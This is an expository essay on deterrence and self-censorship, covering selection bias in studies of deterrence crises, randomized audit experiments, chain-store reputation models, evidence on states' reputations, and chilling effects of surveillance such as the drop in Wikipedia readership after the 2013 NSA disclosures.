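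Lebow and Stein had good reason to worry about some cases. Indonesia's president, Sukarno, threatened to take West Irian from the Netherlands by force while a senior general warned that an invasion would be impossible before mid-1962. A political settlement came before the army thought it would be ready, so it is hard to say whether anybody deterred an attack that Indonesia could not yet make. Even cases with a clear record can be hard to score. Huth and Russett counted the Berlin blockade of 1948 as a success for American deterrence, while an influential earlier study had counted it as a failure.

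But the stricter rule is hard to apply, because documents that would reveal a leader's intentions do not exist for many crises. Huth and Russett also objected that studying only challengers who were serious about attacking would bias the results. Such challengers are the hardest to stop, so a low success rate among them is poor evidence of how often threats work.

### The crises that never happen

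Fearon took the point about bias much further. In his account, states decide whether to enter a crisis partly by judging how likely the defender is to fight. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down will face criticism at home, so a state that only hopes for an easy gain will stay out if it expects resistance. The stronger the defender looks beforehand, the more determined a state must be to challenge it.

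Suppose 40 states would each like to seize a territory, and each would lose 100 by going to war with its defender. Ten of the states value the territory at 10, ten at 30, ten at 50, and ten at 70. Each state starts a crisis only if it would be willing to see the crisis through, given its initial estimate of the risk of war.

If potential attackers put the chance that the defender will fight at 0.2, their expected loss is 20, and the 30 states that would gain more than that start a crisis. The defender then mobilizes its army, which raises their estimate to 0.4 and the expected loss to 40. The ten states that would gain 30 back down and the other 20 attack, so the mobilization has prevented an attack in a third of the crises.

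Suppose instead that the defender looks much tougher, and the states put the chance at 0.6 from the start. Only the ten that would gain 70 start a crisis. When the defender mobilizes, their estimate rises to 0.65. This threat is more believable than the weaker defender's, but all ten attack because an expected loss of 65 is still less than 70. A researcher who looked only at crises would find that the weak defender's threats worked a third of the time and the strong defender's never did, even though the strong defender suffered half as many attacks.

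Fearon argues that in any single crisis, a more believable threat should make an attack less likely. But across a set of crises, the most believable threats tend to occur where the challenger has already accepted that it may have to fight. This would explain why Lebow and Stein found so few successes. By dropping cases where the threats were not very believable, they also dropped the challengers who were easiest to scare off.

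His comparisons within the crisis of July 1914 fit this pattern. Austria expected Serbia to resist its ultimatum, so it believed the threat when Serbia mobilized, but attacked anyway. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have thought the chance that Russia would fight was about even. Russian preparations quickly convinced the Germans that it would, but did not stop them. They thought British intervention less likely still, and some of them doubted it until Britain declared war on August 4. Yet the British threat, which the Germans believed least, came closest to working. After a British warning reached Berlin on the night of July 29, Bethmann cabled Vienna twice urging restraint, but the warning had come too late to hold Austria back.

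In 1903, Germany used gunboats to press Venezuela to pay its debts. Its diplomats had made inquiries in Washington and did not expect the Americans to object. Theodore Roosevelt then assembled a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany agreed to arbitration. Fearon doubts that Roosevelt's actions were good evidence he would have gone to war. They worked because the Germans had expected an easy gain and did not want it badly enough to fight the United States.

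These cases illustrate the argument but are a weak test of it, because Fearon chose them and historians still dispute what the leaders believed. Lebow and Stein attributed the failures to leaders who, under strong pressure to act, ignored warnings or reacted violently to them. Both explanations could be true. Selection would produce the low success rate even if every leader reasoned perfectly, so the rate alone is not evidence of bad reasoning.

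Fearon also questioned whether "success" and "failure" are the right categories. A defender may threaten war while also pushing the state it is protecting to give up some land, and that state might have had to give up much more without the threat. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presents a later dataset, covering crises from 1895 to 1985, in which compromise is an outcome between success and failure. Signorino and Tarar (2006) reanalyzed data from two earlier studies and found that many factors do not steadily raise or lower the chances of successful deterrence or of war. An extra division of troops may therefore help a defender at some force levels and make no difference, or do harm, at others.

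The obvious remedy is to include years without disputes. Huth and Russett (1993), in *General Deterrence between Enduring Rivals*, proposed following pairs of long-standing rivals over time and asking when the challenger starts a military dispute, so that general deterrence can appear in the data as years without one. Other researchers have asked whether states with defense pacts face fewer conflicts. *Theory, data, and deterrence* (2017) answers critics of that work and finds that the pacts' deterrent effect holds under many changes in research design. This is better evidence than a count of crises, but states choose their allies, and those that manage to get a pact may be safer for other reasons.

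### Experiments with announced audits

A government can assign audits at random, which nobody can do with defense pacts. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment of this kind in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a road with public money. Government auditors would normally have checked about 4% of these projects. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come. The other 325 villages served as a comparison.

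Olken measured theft as the gap between what each village claimed to have spent on its road and his estimate of what the road should have cost. His engineers dug ten holes in each road to see how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost when nobody steals any.

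In the comparison villages, 27.7% of the money for the main items in the road was missing, against 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit. Olken settled on a reduction of about eight percentage points, but the estimate varied with the method of analysis, and one version gave a difference of 4.8 points that could easily have been chance. Officials had been billing for materials they never bought, and they did this less when they expected an audit.

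Expecting an audit seems to have mattered more than undergoing one. The engineers finished measuring the roads before the final audits took place. Auditors had already visited one village in each audited subdistrict during construction, to show that the threat was real, but those villages did no better than the ones still waiting. If audits had reduced theft by making officials correct their accounts, the visited villages should have done better. The early visits may still have helped to convince officials in the other villages that audits would come, because officials in the same subdistrict often talk to each other. Officials in those villages therefore reacted to a power that the auditors had not yet used on them but had recently used nearby.

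A large trial in Denmark also separates the two effects. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) sampled more than 40,000 taxpayers and had a random half thoroughly audited. The next year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit. The researchers could therefore study people who received a letter without having had the earlier audit, and people who had been audited but received no letter. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income.

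Neither the past audits nor the threat had any effect on income that somebody else, such as an employer, reported to the tax authorities. People already cheated very little on this income, so there was little for the threat to deter. The effect of the past audits probably includes some anticipation too, since a person who has been audited once may expect another audit.

### Likely penalties and heavy penalties

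In the formula, doubling the chance of a penalty deters as much as doubling its size. Olken's results suggest why it may be hard to raise the chance of a penalty. He made an audit about 25 times as likely and reduced theft by less than a third. Even when an audit was certain, almost 20% of the money was missing.

Part of the reason is that an audit does not itself punish anyone. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts or a failure to ask suppliers for proper bids. Such lapses rarely prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Officials had more to fear from their neighbors, because the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting.

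Village heads who would soon face an election had more to lose from such a meeting. Olken estimated that in audited villages with an election in the next two years, only about 6% of the money was missing. This fits the idea that the likelihood and severity of a penalty reinforce each other, since an audit hardly matters to someone it cannot hurt. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the effect of audits alone, because Olken assigned the audits at random but not the elections.

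He also tried to help villagers notice theft themselves by handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but on average the amount of missing money barely changed. The invitations did reduce theft from wages, probably because workers had a stronger reason to check that they had been paid than most people had to count truckloads of gravel.

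Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. They may therefore have replaced some of the theft with favoritism. A study that measured only theft would have missed this.

### How deterrence fails

A government's secret weapon, like the marksman hidden in his tower, can't deter opponents who don't know about it, but revealing the weapon gives them a chance to prepare. A defender can also benefit when opponents overestimate what it has. Schelling suspected that when Khrushchev boasted of his automatic rockets, he may not have had any that could reach Washington.

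Unclear limits cause trouble even when everyone knows who is stronger. In 1954, the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the United States should not tell its enemies in advance when, where or how it would respond to aggression. This has some merit, because an opponent who knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it, but keeping the line unclear also means that an opponent may cross it by mistake. Fearon suggests that the 1991 war with Iraq may have grown out of the lack of any serious American threat on behalf of Kuwait before Iraq invaded, though other scholars disagree. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld report some evidence that crises are most likely to escalate in their early stages, when neither side yet understands the other's limits or how the other will interpret its actions.

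A threat also fails if the target has little to lose, or thinks it will lose more by waiting. Bethmann was deeply pessimistic about Germany's position in 1914, and believed Russia was becoming less willing to tolerate Austrian actions in the Balkans. For a leader who expects things to get worse, B includes the losses that acting now might prevent. Huth and Russett mention experiments in which people accepted more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so such a leader may be even harder to deter than the formula implies.

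Schelling has a less convincing example of a target who could not be deterred. In the early 1950s, Western diplomats tried to tell Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, what would happen to his country if he did not compromise over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Schelling wonders whether Mossadegh understood them. But a man who understood them and thought control of the oil was worth the damage would have given the same answers.

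Finally, a threat can provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent. If a defender prepares its forces to retaliate quickly, an opponent may expect an attack and strike first. The Cuban missile crisis began with a milder form of this mistake. Lebow and Stein note that the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba partly to deter an American invasion that it expected. The United States had been trying to deter the Soviet Union from doing this, and treated the deployment as a threat serious enough to risk a war over.

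## How reputation makes a rarely used power effective

A defender who expects many challenges might carry out a costly threat against the first challenger to frighten off the rest, but has little reason to do so if only one challenge is expected. In *The chain store paradox*, Selten (1978) showed that this plan can fail completely if everybody knows how many challenges there will be and what each side stands to gain.

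### The chain-store paradox

Suppose a chain has a shop in each of 20 towns, and in each town one local rival is thinking of opening a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, and each can see what happened in the earlier towns. The payoffs below follow the version in Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982).

| What happens in a town | Rival gets | Chain gets |
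|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters and the chain shares the market | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival enters and the chain starts a price war | −0.5 | −1 |

A price war costs the chain 1 more than sharing would. If the war kept out even one later rival, the chain would gain 2, so fighting early looks worthwhile.

But in the last town, the chain has no future rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the last rival, who knows this, will enter. Since she will enter whatever happens in the nineteenth town, the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same argument applies to the eighteenth town and all the way back to the first, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain never fights. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that by this logic, the next rival will expect the chain to share even if it has fought every rival so far.

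Selten himself found it more natural for the chain to fight in the early towns and share only near the end, hence the paradox.

The argument depends on there being a last town. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the towns go on forever, the threat of price wars can keep every rival out, provided the chain cares enough about future profits. But it is equally consistent for every rival to enter and for the chain to share the market in every town, and countless outcomes are possible in between, so the version with endless towns predicts very little.

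### A small doubt about the chain

Kreps and Wilson's model still has a last town, but rivals are unsure of the chain's payoffs. The rivals think the chain might be a fighter, meaning that it would gain more from a price war than from sharing. Its costs might be unusually low, or its owner might enjoy being tough. The chain knows whether it is a fighter or an ordinary chain with the payoffs in the table. Milgrom and Roberts independently reached similar results with a model in which rivals suspect that the chain follows a simple rule of always fighting.

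A rival's payoff from entering is b if the chain doesn't fight (0.5 in the table) and b − 1 if it starts a price war. She therefore stays out if she thinks the chance of a price war is greater than b. In the last town, only a fighter would start one, so the last rival stays out if f, the probability she assigns to the chain being a fighter, is greater than b.

With two towns left, an ordinary chain might also fight to pass for a fighter. Suppose f is below b. If ordinary chains always fought here, the last rival would learn nothing from a price war and would enter anyway, so the chain would gain nothing by fighting. If they never fought, a price war would prove that the chain was a fighter, and an ordinary chain would then want to start one. In equilibrium, an ordinary chain fights just often enough that, after a price war, the last rival puts the chance that the chain is a fighter at exactly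 b and is indifferent between entering and staying out.

Since a fighter always fights, Bayes' rule makes the belief after a price war equal to f divided by the overall chance of a price war. For this to come to b, the overall chance must be f/b. The second-to-last rival stays out if that is greater than b, which means that f must be greater than b². Repeating the argument for earlier towns gives the general rule. With n towns left, the next rival stays out if

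f > bⁿ

The table shows how strong the suspicion has to be.

| Towns left | Suspicion needed if b = 0.5 | Suspicion needed if b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.2% |

If b is 0.5 and ten towns are left, a suspicion of one in a thousand makes a price war just likely enough to keep the next rival out. With eleven or more left, even an ordinary chain would certainly fight. The rival stays out even though she is 99.9% sure that the chain would rather share the market if this were the only town. When rivals have more to gain from entering, as in the right-hand column, the chain can deter them only if their suspicion is stronger or more towns are left.

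### How a reputation runs out

Suppose b is 0.5 and the rivals in the 20 towns start with a suspicion of 10%. This is enough to deter a rival when four towns are left but not when three are, so the first 17 rivals stay out. Because the chain doesn't act in those towns, the rivals learn nothing about it, and the suspicion is still 10% when the eighteenth rival makes her decision.

She enters. A fighter would certainly start a price war, and an ordinary chain would do so one time in three, so the overall chance of a price war is 40%. That makes entering worth 0.1 to her on average.

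If the chain shares, everyone knows that it is ordinary, and the last two rivals enter as well. If it fights, the suspicion that it is not ordinary rises to 25%, and the nineteenth rival may or may not enter. If she stays out, the suspicion is too weak to deter the last rival, who enters. If she enters and the chain fights again, the suspicion rises to 50%, and the last rival may or may not enter. An ordinary chain will share if the last rival enters.

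An ordinary chain earns 34 from the first 17 towns without starting a price war, and on average nothing from the last three. If its rivals had known it was ordinary, it would have earned nothing in any town.

Milgrom and Roberts expect price wars to be rare, because only the most determined rivals will risk one. They calculated how many price wars a chain that always fights would have to fight. Suppose a price war is worth 0 to a rival, sharing the market is worth 1, and staying out is worth at least 0.75. If rivals initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain always fights, at most four will ever enter, however many towns there are. If they initially see a one-in-a-billion chance, at most 14 will.

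### When a reputation is worth defending

A reputation is worth more to an actor that can use it often and cares about the future. With the payoffs above, an ordinary chain will share the market as soon as anyone enters if it values profit in the next town at less than a third of the same profit now. Its rivals know this, so a suspicion below 50% no longer deters them.

The chain can sometimes deter a rival who knows for certain that it is ordinary. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, the chain faces one rival in each of two towns and thinks there is an even chance that the second knows it is ordinary. A price war in the first town would cost the chain 0.2, and having the second town to itself would be worth 1. Fighting would keep the second rival out only if she was unsure, so fighting would gain the chain 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average. The first rival can work this out too, and she stays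 out because she knows the chain would fight to protect its reputation with the second.

If the rival also has a reputation to protect, the two may fight. Kreps and Wilson studied a single rival with repeated chances to enter, when neither side is sure how tough the other is. Each may keep fighting at a loss in the hope that the other will give up first. Milgrom and Roberts thought this closely resembled the price wars between two American coffee brands, Folger's and Maxwell House. Those wars may have persuaded the owner of Folger's not to enter New York City.

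Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that reputation is easy to destroy in their model, since a chain that shares a market once can never deter anyone again, and that this makes reputation more valuable. They also suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing what the players are initially unsure about. A model of this kind therefore can't show whether real opponents judge each other by their records, which scholars of international relations have debated for decades.

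### Do states judge each other by their past conduct?

President Truman defended American intervention in Korea in 1950 by warning that a failure to respond would invite aggression elsewhere. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), the political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued that a reputation is not worth fighting for. He studied three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia-Herzegovina. In his theory, leaders attribute behavior they dislike to the other side's character and behavior they welcome to circumstances. They welcome an adversary's backing down, so they don't expect it to back down next time. A state can therefore gain a reputation among its adversaries for standing firm, but not for weakness. If the chain's rivals reasoned this way, sharing a market once would not give the chain a reputation for weakness.

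*America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013) quotes Mercer's later account of Korea, in which the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, was certain that his country's credibility was at stake. The French had nearly the opposite worry, according to a further passage in The American Conservative's *The Cult of "Credibility"*. They feared that American resolve would start a major war over a place of little strategic value.

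Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, examined German decisions in the crises of the 1930s, when Britain and France were trying to appease Hitler. He found that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favored the Allies and dismissed them once it favored Germany. Allied concessions accumulated as the balance shifted, so the timing alone doesn't show which of the two led German leaders to dismiss the threats. The conclusion therefore depends largely on the reasons they gave in their discussions, and Press found that they did not cite the Allies' past behavior.

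Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, argue that this kind of evidence is likely to miss reputation even where it matters. A leader may conclude from an opponent's past retreats that the opponent cares little about an issue, but later mention only the conclusion. They also think crises are the wrong place to look, partly because of the selection effects Fearon described. By the time a crisis starts, leaders have already taken the past into account and are watching for new information.

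One example is Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory. The Argentine foreign minister, Costa Méndez, believed that since the Suez crisis of 1956 Britain had always made deals over colonial issues and never relied on force. The Argentines discussed this record before the invasion but hardly at all afterward, so a study of the Falklands crisis alone would have missed it. They also drew the wrong conclusion from the record, since Britain did fight.

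### Counting challenges

To look beyond crises, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a list of 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other. They gave a country a bad reputation if it had yielded in an earlier dispute without using force, and a good one if it had fought and won. They treated both reputations as fading over ten years. They also allowed for other influences on conflict, including military and economic strength, alliances, distance and democracy.

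Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for a decade. Part of the difference arose because some countries get into more disputes of every kind, but the risk was still more than double after the researchers allowed for this. Among potential challengers that had not opposed the country when it yielded, the increase was about 60%.

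Recent victories also seemed to make challenges less likely. Countries that had not won a fight in the past decade were 50% more likely to face a challenge than those that had won one the year before. This result is less secure, because it appears only when the analysis controls for how many disputes a country has been in.

The largest effect was in territorial disputes. A country that had yielded in one the year before was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect could have been due to chance. A change of leader made no clear difference.

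The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, in War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), replied that these data don't show what anybody thought, because they record only who won and lost. Other countries may leave a frequent winner alone because it is good at winning. A temporary weakness, such as a divided government, might also lead a country to yield and attract new challengers, even if none of them knew that it had yielded. The results on land count somewhat against temporary weakness as the explanation, because a general weakness should invite territorial challenges whatever the country had yielded over. But a country with a badly defended border could both yield over land and face further claims to it.

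Pfundstein Chamberlain studied American threats meant to make other states change their behavior. She found that the United States carried out every such threat it made in a crisis between 1945 and 2007 if the target did not give way, yet most of those made after the Cold War failed. Before the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein expected an American attack and still refused to give in. She thinks he doubted that the United States would accept or inflict the losses needed to remove him, which would mean he thought the response likely but underestimated how much he would lose. Her cases are all crises, though, so they leave out any state that gave the United States no reason to threaten it.

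In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had already cited evidence from other settings. Countries that honor their alliances get better terms from later partners, and governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges. The second case is much like the chain store's because a government may face several separatist groups in turn, and each can see how it treated the earlier ones.

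### Newer tests

In *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, Myrick and Marble (2026) studied public opinion around the time of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021. They compared the answers of 17,258 people in 24 countries surveyed within 30 days of the fall of Kabul. Approval of American leadership fell by about 4.7 percentage points, and approval of Russia and China did not rise correspondingly. But the survey measured approval, and someone can disapprove of a government while fully expecting it to defend its allies.

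Myrick and Marble also describe experiments in which researchers did ask about American commitments. South Koreans reminded of the withdrawal became more confident in those commitments if they recognized that it might free American resources for East Asia. In the chain-store model, every rival reads a retreat as weakness, but these South Koreans seem to have considered what the retreat would allow the United States to do next.

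Fighting can be just as ambiguous. After 18 American soldiers died in an incident in Somalia in 1993, President Clinton sent more troops and warned that giving in would make it "open season on Americans". The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026) describes research by the political scientist Joshua Schwartz, who tested this reasoning with survey experiments in the United States and Britain, statistics and historical cases. He found that fighting to show resolve can leave a country's public and leaders less willing to fight again, and that adversaries may notice. The risk is greater if the war is costly, ends in defeat, aims to overthrow a government, or has little to do with the country's own security. The model leaves out this risk because a price war never makes the chain less willing to fight another, so each one can only improve its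 reputation.

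## Self-censorship under the threat of punishment or surveillance

The rivals who stayed out of the chain's towns gave up their own profits, but people who keep quiet for fear of a penalty often withhold something that would have been worth more to others than to themselves. This is self-censorship if what they withhold is lawful or harmless. A chilling effect is the wider loss of legitimate activity, such as reading or meeting, caused by fear of a rule, a penalty or surveillance. It can occur even if none of these is ever used.

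Suppose a woman discovers that her town is overpaying the mayor's friend to repair the roads. If she wrote to the newspaper, each of the town's 1,000 households would save $5, including hers. But she does some work for the town and thinks she would have a 10% chance of losing that work, which would cost her $100. Her expected loss is $10, twice what she would gain, so she says nothing and the town loses $5,000. A modest threat can suppress very valuable speech because the speaker bears all the risk and gets little of the benefit.

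Both governments and private parties can punish speech. *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert, 2025) lists job loss, ostracism and violence among the things people fear. But most of the legal writing is about governments, and *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) is the classic account. Courts make mistakes, the law is often unclear, and even a successful defense takes time and money, so people have some reason to fear prosecution even for lawful speech. Schauer concluded that if wrongly punishing speech is worse than wrongly allowing it, the rules should protect some speech that does not deserve protection.

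In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court reasoned that fear of punishment can keep people from speaking. To convict someone of making threats, prosecutors must now prove that the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk of making the target fear for her safety. Norton (2025) agrees in *Fear and Free Speech* that fear of punishment deprives the public of opinions and facts. She adds that people who fear violence from a speaker also say less, so a rule that reduces speakers' fear of punishment can silence the people they frighten.

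### Vague limits

Soviet censors worked from handbooks of forbidden phrases. The Chinese Communist Party has mostly left writers and editors to judge the risks for themselves, as the China scholar Perry Link explained in *China: The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, a 2002 essay on ChinaFile. Link compared the Party's power to censor to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier. It hardly ever moves, but everyone beneath it adjusts what they do.

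In 2001, the Chinese authorities arrested two sociologists, Gao Zhan and Li Shaomin, and accused them of collecting "internal" documents. Some documents of this kind were on sale in bookshops, and many other scholars used them without trouble. Other scholars didn't know what the two had done wrong, so they couldn't be sure of avoiding it themselves. One young professor at an American university canceled a research trip to China even though she studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. She didn't think her topic was dangerous, but she didn't know which topics were. Link suspected that a record number of overseas Chinese scholars canceled trips that summer, but had no statistics.

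Vagueness helped the authorities in other ways. When Li asked why they had arrested him, his captors said he knew the reason. A detainee who has to guess may confess to something the police had not heard about. And if many people break a rule, officials can use it against anyone they choose.

A simple calculation shows why people stay well within a vague limit. Suppose a writer can choose how critical to make an article, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as critical as she would like), and each point is worth 1 to her. The censors punish anything above 60, and punishment would be a loss of 100 to her. If she knows the limit, she writes at 60. If she knows only that it is somewhere between 40 and 80, with every point equally likely, each point above 40 gains her 1 but adds 2.5 to her expected loss, so she stops at 40. She gives up 20 points of criticism that the censors would have allowed.

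If the punishment took only 50 from her, she would still stop at a limit she knew to be 60. But under the vague limit, she would do better to write at 100 and accept the punishment, which leaves her with 50, than to stop at 40. Vagueness therefore helps a government that can punish severely, but it may backfire if the punishment is light.

Link (2025), in *How the Anaconda in the Chandelier Induces Self-Censorship*, says that unclear instructions make people censor themselves more than they need to. *The Long Shadow of Chinese Blacklists on American Academe* describes a Princeton student who turned down an internship at Human Rights Watch after hearing about a blacklist, even though her professor had told her that it would not ruin her future. The professor may well have been right, but the student could not find out without taking the internship.

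American courts can strike down any criminal law that is too vague, and they hold laws about speech to a stricter standard. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a related doctrine, overbreadth, which applies when a law forbids a good deal of protected speech along with speech that the state may punish. Even a defendant whose own speech was punishable can have such a law struck down. This makes sense because people who stay silent because of the law have done nothing that would bring them before a court.

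### When people can't tell whether anyone is watching

In the 1780s, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the Panopticon, a prison in which a ring of cells surrounds a central tower. An inspector in the tower can see into every cell, but blinds hide him from the inmates, who never know whether he is looking at them.

Suppose the inspector watches each cell a tenth of the time. If the inmates could see him, they could safely break rules whenever he looked elsewhere. Because they can't, they face a 0.1 chance of detection whenever they break a rule. If an inmate's loss from punishment would be 50, this chance deters him from any violation worth less than 5 to him. Hiding the inspector thus removes the inmates' safe moments without any additional watching, as long as they know about the tower.

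### A model of dissent and punishment

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, combined surveillance and punishment in one model. Each citizen would like to express a certain level of dissent, from 0 to 1, and decides how much of it to express. The authority decides how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch and how severely to punish. It notices extreme dissent more easily than mild dissent. If its level of surveillance is v and a citizen expresses dissent a, the chance that it notices is

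v + (1 − v) × a

Citizens also have a level of boldness, which is how much they value each unit of dissent they express.

Suppose the authority tolerates dissent up to 0.2, v is 0.5, every offense brings a penalty of 1, and all citizens have a boldness of 3. A citizen who would like to express 0.4 gains 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 by doing so rather than stopping at 0.2. The chance of detection is 0.7, so the expected loss is 0.7, and this citizen stops at 0.2. A citizen who would like to express 0.8 gains 1.8, has an expected loss of 0.9, and speaks out. Moderate critics, who would like to express between 0.2 and 0.44, therefore censor themselves, while more radical critics speak out. If the penalty rises to 3, everyone stays within the limit.

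The pattern reverses if the penalty grows with the offense. Suppose it is 4 times the amount by which a citizen exceeds the limit. Citizens who want to express dissent of 0.35 or less now express all of it, because small offenses are harder to notice and carry smaller penalties. More radical citizens cut back to 0.35. Daymude and colleagues think this fits China, where the "lying flat" meme of 2021 rejected the culture of overwork but mostly stayed in low-stakes online spaces.

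The authority wants as little dissent as possible, but it also wants to punish as little as possible. Its best policy is to tolerate no dissent, detect all of it and threaten a penalty so severe that nobody speaks. In the version of the model with a fixed penalty, any penalty above 2.4 is enough if nobody wants to express dissent above 0.8. The authority then never has to punish anyone, so an observer who counted punishments would see no sign of repression.

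This result assumes that citizens fully believe the threat. The model also leaves out the cost of surveillance, which for a real government includes police, informers and equipment.

A government may not know how bold its citizens are, or be able to introduce such a policy all at once. Daymude and colleagues therefore simulated an authority that makes small random changes to its policy and keeps the ones that leave it better off. In one run with 100,000 citizens, the authority began with a low limit and weak enforcement, and everyone spoke freely. It then became more tolerant, because punishing so many people would have been too great a burden. Later it gradually lowered the limit again while increasing surveillance and penalties. Citizens who had given up a little expression to stay within the limit gave up more each time it fell. Punishments rose for a while as the authority dealt with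 the boldest citizens, then almost disappeared as they gave in too.

When citizens were bolder on average and wanted to express a moderate amount of dissent, however, the authority almost never found a policy that silenced them, and it ended up tolerating nearly everything. Daymude and colleagues conclude that resisting early can deter an authority from becoming more extreme. That conclusion depends on the authority moving in small steps and giving up any change that leaves it worse off. A government that planned ahead might accept a year of burdensome punishment to keep citizens silent for decades with little further punishment.

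### Hidden opinions

In The Wire China's *Perry Link on Living with the Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2025), Link distinguishes public opinion from public expression and says that the Chinese Communist Party controls only expression. The economist Timur Kuran studied this difference in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), where he used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. People judge what others think partly from what they say, so each person who hides an opinion makes it look rarer and others more reluctant to express it.

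People who rely on public statements can be badly misled. Link's 2002 essay describes Gordon Chang, a lawyer who spent years introducing American companies to China. Chang heard Westerners privately describe an economy full of corruption and bad loans, but the same people published bland and optimistic reports.

Kuran also explained why this kind of silence can end suddenly. Suppose all ten people in a department dislike their manager's plan. One will object whatever the others do. Two will object once two colleagues have, and the other seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. Only one person objects, because nobody is willing to be the second. Then one of the two who needed two colleagues becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She objects, so the other one does too, followed by the person who needed three, and so on until all ten are objecting. Nobody has changed their mind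 about the plan, but to an outsider, nine supporters seem to have become critics.

Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants. Small differences in courage can determine whether a protest spreads, and they are hard to observe beforehand. That also makes the theory difficult to test, since it can account for either a sudden revolt or continued quiet.

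In the model by Daymude and colleagues, a citizen's risk does not fall when others speak out. In preliminary simulations, they let citizens influence each other's boldness and desire to dissent, and found that this alone did not allow a small group of bold dissidents to start a mass movement. Kuran's employees, by contrast, do not need to be persuaded, because each new objector makes it safer for the rest to say what they already think.

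Long silence may also change what people think. Link noticed that scholars who observe a taboo for years come to feel it is natural, and that he too found it harder than it should be to contradict Beijing's "fundamental principles". If this is common, a country where people have kept quiet for decades may have fewer hidden dissenters than we would expect from Kuran's theory.

### Reading and searching after the 2013 disclosures

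Measuring a chilling effect means estimating what people would have said or read if they had not been afraid. Schauer thought the theory's assumptions about behavior were probably unprovable. Researchers got an unusual opportunity to test for the effect in June 2013, when newspapers revealed PRISM, a secret online surveillance program, by publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). PRISM already existed, so any sudden change in behavior would have come from people learning about it.

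Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the subjects from a list of keywords used by the Department of Homeland Security. He fitted one trend line to the months before the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the two lines in June 2013.

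| Articles | Immediate change in monthly views |
|---|---|
| All 48 articles on terrorism | Down by more than 30% |
| The same, without the article on Hamas | Down by just under 25% |
| The 30 that raised most privacy concerns | Down by about 26% |
| 25 articles on domestic security | No clear change |
| All of English Wikipedia | Down by about 15% |

Penney left out the Hamas article in later tests because two wars in Gaza had caused huge jumps in its readership. Even without it, the trend changed. Views grew by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures and fell by about 26,000 a month afterward.

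Surveillance cannot explain the whole decline, because views fell across all of Wikipedia. Penney estimated that at least 10 percentage points remained after allowing for the site-wide drop. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised his careful methods but noted that he had counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That move could account for some of the long decline, but it is less likely to explain the sudden drop, because the articles on domestic security should have lost desktop readers too. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look larger.

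Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had already studied Google searches and, as Penney reports, found that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5% after June 2013. Some news reports claimed Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called this a wild exaggeration but accepted a small, definite change. In the United States, total searches kept growing while searches for words that might interest the government fell slightly, and other countries showed no such change.

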